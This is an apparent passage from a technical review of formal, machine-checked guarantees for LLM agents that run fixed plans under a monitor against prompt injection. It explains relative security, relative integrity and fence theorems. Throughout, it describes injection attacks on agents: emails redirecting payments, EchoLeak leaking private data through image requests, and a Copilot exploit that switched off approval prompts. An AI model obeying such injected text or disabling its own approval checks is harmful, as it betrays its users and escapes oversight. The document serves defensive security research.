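In Multi-CaMeL, a tool's reply can determine which of two prewritten requests an agent sends. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation, since both requests were in the plan. Zingrillo and colleagues do, because they define data-flow integrity as requiring that untrusted data not influence which authorised branch runs. Read literally, this definition would forbid the plan for Bob's kettles, and COBRA doesn't meet it either, because a value from a web page can still select a branch if it satisfies the limits.

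The example of Bob's kettles best supports the view that the plan merely worked as written. The user chose to let an email decide whether to pay. A human clerk with the same instruction would also pay if the email lied, and nobody would say that the email had taken control of the clerk. Dongol's comparison with an agent that never obeys injected text leads to the same conclusion.

The defence is much weaker for screen agents. Most of their branches exist because the planner couldn't see the screen, not because the user wanted outside content to decide anything. Someone who asks an agent to look up a medicine has not agreed to let an advertiser choose the website. It seems fair to call the false email a deception and the advertisement a subversion, even though the interpreter does the same thing in both cases, because the user meant to delegate the choice only in the first. An ordinary plan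 doesn't record whether the user meant to delegate a choice. COBRA's limits on each branch partly record this, but a model writes them by predicting what the user would accept.

Foerster and colleagues note that because the whole plan exists before it runs, people could inspect or approve it first. This would work well for the three-line plan about Bob's kettles, where a careful user might notice that the email supplies the account number. But few users would read a 213-line plan with 40 branches before letting an agent look up a medicine.

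## Machine-checked proofs: what a fixed plan under a monitor guarantees

Experiments test fixed plans only against the attacks somebody tried. In November 2026, Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey published two papers that prove results about every attack of a stated kind. One covers injections that leak data, and the other covers injections that cause unwanted actions. The proofs are written in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step.

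### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

The hard part is deciding what to prove. Noninterference is too strict for useful agents, so people usually list permitted exceptions. Dongol objects that someone would have to write a new list for each task, and that the list describes what the agent may reveal rather than what an injection adds.

Treating every obeyed instruction as a breach doesn't work either. Suppose an assistant sends its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A stranger instead emails an instruction to send the calendar, and the model obeys. The stranger has learned nothing that a meeting request wouldn't have revealed.

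Dongol therefore compares the deployed agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor with the same trusted inputs. The reference agent's model still reads untrusted text as data, so it can summarise an email or find an account number in it, but it never follows an instruction in that text. The deployed agent passes if an injection gains the attacker nothing beyond what the reference agent would allow. Researchers first used this kind of comparison for processors that execute instructions speculatively, to separate the leaks that speculation causes from those the program has anyway.

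The agent in Dongol's main model is less restricted than CaMeL, where only the interpreter can call tools. In Dongol's agent, the language model that reads an email can also request a tool call that isn't in the plan, and the monitor has to deny it. Dongol lets the attacker choose which texts the language model treats as instructions and when it follows them, so a general result doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists injection.

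### Relative security

An agent is relatively secure if every leak it has is one the reference agent already has. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker supplies the same content but sees different results, so that what the attacker sees depends on a secret. In Dongol's notation:

∀ τ₁, τ₂ ∈ *Tr*ₒ. *Act*(τ₁) = *Act*(τ₂) ∧ *Obs*(τ₁) ≠ *Obs*(τ₂) ⟹ ∃ τ̂₁, τ̂₂ ∈ *Tr*ᵥ. *match*(τ₁, τ₂, τ̂₁, τ̂₂)

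- *Tr*ₒ is the set of completed runs of the deployed agent, and *Tr*ᵥ is the same for the reference agent. The runs τ₁ and τ₂ belong to the deployed agent, and a hat marks a run of the reference agent.
- *Act*(τ) is the untrusted content that the agent reads during run τ, and *Obs*(τ) is the list of tool calls that the attacker can see.
- *match* means that the two reference runs are also a leak, and that each has the same secrets and the same starting memory and trusted inputs as its counterpart.

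The attacker may send the reference agent different text than it sends the agent being tested. The calendar assistant therefore passes, because a genuine meeting request makes the reference agent send the same calendar. If the assistant also held a password reset code and an email got it to include the code in its reply, it would fail, because no email would make the reference agent do that.

### Relative integrity

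Relative integrity is about actions. For each run, one writes down the trusted inputs that the agent read and the actions it took, in order. An agent has relative integrity if every such sequence that an attacker can influence is one the reference agent could also produce from the same trusted inputs. Dongol defines it as follows:

∀ τ₁, τ₂ ∈ *Tr*ₒ. *T*(τ₁) = *T*(τ₂) ∧ *TE*(τ₁) ≠ *TE*(τ₂) ⟹ ∃ τ̂₁, τ̂₂ ∈ *Tr*ᵥ. *corr*(τ̂₁[0], τ₁[0]) ∧ *corr*(τ̂₂[0], τ₂[0]) ∧ *TE*(τ̂₁) = *TE*(τ₁) ∧ *TE*(τ̂₂) = *TE*(τ₂)

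Here *T*(τ) is the list of trusted inputs in a run, and *TE*(τ) is the sequence of trusted inputs and effects (the actions the monitor allowed). The term *corr*(τ̂₁[0], τ₁[0]) means that the two runs start with the same memory and trusted inputs.

The part before the arrow picks out pairs of runs with the same trusted inputs but different sequences. Something other than the trusted inputs must have caused the difference, normally the attacker's text. An agent that paid both Bob and Mallory regardless of what the invoice said would have a serious bug, but no outsider would have caused it. No such pair of runs would exist, so the agent would pass.

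The sequence also records the order of inputs and actions. Suppose the user sends a cancellation at a point when the agent would normally have already paid. If an attacker delayed the payment until after the cancellation, the inputs and actions would be the same, but a reference agent that honours cancellations could never produce them in that order.

### The four invoices

Suppose the agent that pays Bob's latest invoice obeys any instruction it finds in the email:

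| The invoice | What the agent does | Could the reference agent do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Is an ordinary invoice | Pays Bob | Yes |
| Contains an instruction to change the payee to Mallory | Pays Mallory | Yes, if the payee field named Mallory |
| Contains an instruction to pay Mallory £1,000 as well | Makes two payments | No, because the plan makes only one |
| Contains an instruction to delete Bob's email afterwards | Pays Bob and deletes the email | No, because the plan deletes nothing |

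The plan has one payment command and never returns to it, so counting the payments proves that no invoice can make the reference agent pay twice.

Other researchers would also reject the changed payee. Zingrillo and colleagues define a violation as including cases where an attacker's data supplies an argument that steers an approved plan in the attacker's favour. *TraceGrant* (2026) describes a monitor that blocked a similar payment in an AgentDojo test. An injected instruction had changed both the recipient and the amount, and neither followed from the invoice details that the monitor had accepted as evidence.

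The right verdict depends on how much of the invoice Mallory can write. Dongol's example treats the whole email as untrusted, so Mallory could have filled in the payee field herself. If Bob's billing software filled in that field securely and Mallory could write only a note underneath, the instruction would let her change a payee she couldn't otherwise change. The test would catch this only if the payee field counted as a trusted input, because the reference agent would then always pay Bob and the changed payee would fail.

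Dongol's verdict therefore seems right for an email that an outsider controls completely. To protect the payment itself, Dongol recommends adding a check to the plan, such as requiring the payee to be one of the user's contacts, and verifying it on the reference agent, which involves no injection. If the deployed agent has relative integrity, the check then holds for every run whose sequence an attacker can change.

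### Keeping noninterference and marking the exceptions

Garby and colleagues show that noninterference can still be useful if programs declare their exceptions. They define LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and use Lean, another proof checker, to prove a form of noninterference for every LLMbda program that doesn't use exceptions. If a user asks the agent to find a friend's payment details on a website and send $50, the program has to endorse those details before the payment tool will accept them. The planner writes the endorsement before it sees any outside content, so nobody has to write a list by hand.

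The proofs also show that endorsing a value can't cause secrets to leak, though an endorsed account number could still be the wrong one.

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attempted attacks. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 36 of 48 honest runs when it could endorse values and 30 when it couldn't. The sample is too small to establish the size of that difference, but its direction is as expected.

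### When both tests pass and the agent is still unsafe

An agent can have relative security and relative integrity and still be unsafe, because the reference agent may reproduce the leak in one run and the actions in another. Relative robustness requires the same reference runs to reproduce both.

Dongol's example, adapted from a public benchmark for customer service agents, is a support desk that gives out order details. The plan reads the order details and the customer's stored credential, such as a name and zip code. It then reads an email and uses a model without tools to check whether the email contains the credential. If the model outputs yes, the plan sends the details in reply. An attacker who doesn't know the credential sends an email that makes the model output yes.

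The desk has relative security because it replies differently to right and wrong credentials, so even an honest email lets a stranger test a guess. It has relative integrity because a customer who quoted the right credential would get the same reply. The desk fails only relative robustness, because the attacker's text unlocks the details for every credential, while an honest email can unlock them for only one.

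The repair is to have the model extract the credential from the email and have ordinary code compare it with the stored one. Dongol proves that this gives relative robustness for every possible model.

Dongol also replayed recordings from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect accounts with a prompt that contains a secret code. A single input had opened 43 of the 77 working accounts on which somebody had tried it, although those 43 used 36 different codes. When an ordinary program compared the input with the secret code instead, it rejected the input every time. The recordings are at least two years old, so current models might resist this input better, but the program's check doesn't depend on a model's resistance.

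### The fence theorem

Suppose an agent looks up its user's account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary. An injection in the email gets the model to request a web page whose address contains the account number. The plan never fetches web pages, so the monitor can safely withdraw the fetching tool when the email arrives. Dongol calls such a rule a fence and proves that it works for every plan under these conditions:

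- The plan is final before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a trusted interpreter runs it.
- At or before the first untrusted read, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call.
- Nothing restores any of those tools later.
- Each instruction the model obeys produces a single tool call, though its arguments may contain secrets.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, which doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
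- The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their exact timing, and sees nothing when the monitor denies a call.
- The run eventually ends.

The proof compares the deployed agent with the reference agent step by step. When the deployed agent takes a step of the plan, the reference agent takes the same step, and the monitor treats both alike. When the deployed agent requests an injected call, the monitor denies it without changing its own state, and the reference agent waits. The two agents therefore take the same actions and reveal the same information. In the later paper, Dongol extends the result to relative integrity and relative robustness.

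If an agent runs indefinitely, its model must also eventually stop obeying injections. The monitor may restore the agent's tools only in a fresh session that clears all untrusted text from the model's context. If an old email containing an injection is still in the context when the monitor restores a tool, the injection can cause the model to use that tool.

The theorem suits agents that read and summarise. It is much less useful for agents that must act on what they read, because the fence also blocks the plan's own use of the withdrawn tools. It also does not cover false answers from a model without tools, as in CaMeL, because there is no injected call for the monitor to deny.

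### Where to put the lock

A plan can also raise the fence itself by calling a lock, which withdraws the tool for sending messages for the rest of the run. Dongol compares three positions for the lock in a plan that reads an untrusted email:

| Position | Order of steps | What an injected message can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret |
| Middle | Read the email, lock, read a secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
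| Early | Lock, then read the email | Nothing, because the monitor denies the message |

Only the early lock is secure against every injected call. A lock in the middle position takes effect before the agent reads the secret, but agents often hold private data from earlier work, and an injection can send that data before the lock.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

An approval lets an agent send something after it has read untrusted content. Suppose Alice's agent reads an email, shows her a reply and sends it once she approves. If her approval permits the next message whatever it contains, the model can follow an injected instruction just after she approves and send her private data instead. That message also uses up the approval, so the reply she approved never goes out.

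If the approval covers only the exact text of the reply, an injected message passes only if it is identical to that reply, so the attacker receives nothing that Alice didn't approve. This per-call authorization is stricter than tool gating, but here it requires no extra work from Alice, since she has already seen the reply.

Timing can still leak a small amount of information. If the private data equals the approved reply, the injected message goes out one step before the planned one would have. An attacker who can measure that difference learns that the two are equal. This hardly matters for most users, but it shows that a proof about the contents of messages doesn't automatically cover their timing.

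An allowlist of web addresses can prevent a leak and still permit an unwanted action. If the agent may fetch only one harmless address, the request can't carry a secret in its text, but an injection can cause a fetch that isn't in the plan. The attacker may also learn something from whether the fetch happens.

### Verdicts on published attacks

Dongol also built formal models of several published attacks. EchoLeak fails relative security because, when the email is the same but the private data differs, Copilot requests different images, while the reference agent requests the same image each time.

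EchoLeak passes relative integrity because the reference agent would make the same request if it received an email that already contained an image address with the same private data. This result offers little reassurance by itself, because an attacker could hardly write that email without already knowing the data. If Copilot's answers contained only text, the attack would fail relative integrity too.

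CVE-2025-53773 gets the opposite result. Relative security holds because the reported attack, which switched off Copilot's approval prompts and started a calculator, revealed nothing. Relative integrity fails because the reference agent would never have run that command. A command that sent out a private file would presumably fail both tests. The fence theorem doesn't apply because a permitted file edit could switch off the monitor's protection.

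Two repairs restore all three properties in the models. For EchoLeak, a fence can withdraw image fetching when the agent reads the email, though this also blocks images in legitimate emails. For Copilot's settings, keeping the approval policy where the agent can't change it is enough. Microsoft made a similar change in version 1.104 of its editor, which asks the user before the agent edits a project's settings files.

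A third model covers an AgentDojo banking attack in which a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. The attack leaks no data but causes a second payment, so only relative integrity detects it. A fence would block the attack, but it would also block payment of the bill. A list of known payees lets the bill through and blocks an attacker who isn't on the list, but an injection could still trigger a second payment to a listed company.

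### What the proofs leave out

The proofs assume a correct plan. If the plan is flawed, the reference agent has the same flaws, so the comparison doesn't reveal them. The theory doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes along, because they have no fixed plan to compare with. This excludes many coding agents and the assistants that operate a screen one step at a time.

They also assume that a trusted interpreter runs the plan and that every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor. The faults Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter show that the first assumption can fail in practice. The second fails if the agent has a browser that the monitor doesn't control.

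The requirement for a fresh session can also fail. Dongol models an attack on ChatGPT in which a web page planted an instruction in the assistant's long-term memory. Starting a new conversation cleared the context, but loading the memory brought the instruction back. The fix is to treat that memory as untrusted content.

A more powerful injection can get around the monitor. If the injected instruction is obeyed and can run a small program that changes the plan's variables, the program can put a secret into a message the plan was going to send anyway. Discarding the program's changes prevents this.

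Dongol leaves out side channels other than the timing of steps, and tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. Dongol also excludes poisoned tools, although an appendix models one reported form, in which a malicious tool's description contains an instruction. In that case, the fence works if the agent treats the description as untrusted and withdraws the right tools before the model can act on it.

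Machine checking doesn't show that a model matches the software it represents. Dongol's model of EchoLeak has one email and one item of private data, and omits Copilot's search through many documents. Dongol produced the proofs with help from Claude Code, and Isabelle checked them all, but people still had to compare the formal definitions with those in the paper. *PerMIT* (2026) proves results in Lean about agents' long-term memory, but it too supports the match between its formal model and the paper's definitions by argument, without a machine check. Garby and colleagues narrow the gap between model and software by proving results about the same interpreter that runs the agent, but their proofs don't cover the code that contacts the language model over the network.

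Fixed plans also rule out some tasks. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a web agent that can't carry out a request to find the boss's email and do whatever it says, because the steps depend on the email's contents.

Finally, relative security doesn't require the agent to finish its task. A monitor that denied every call would satisfy it, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same abilities.
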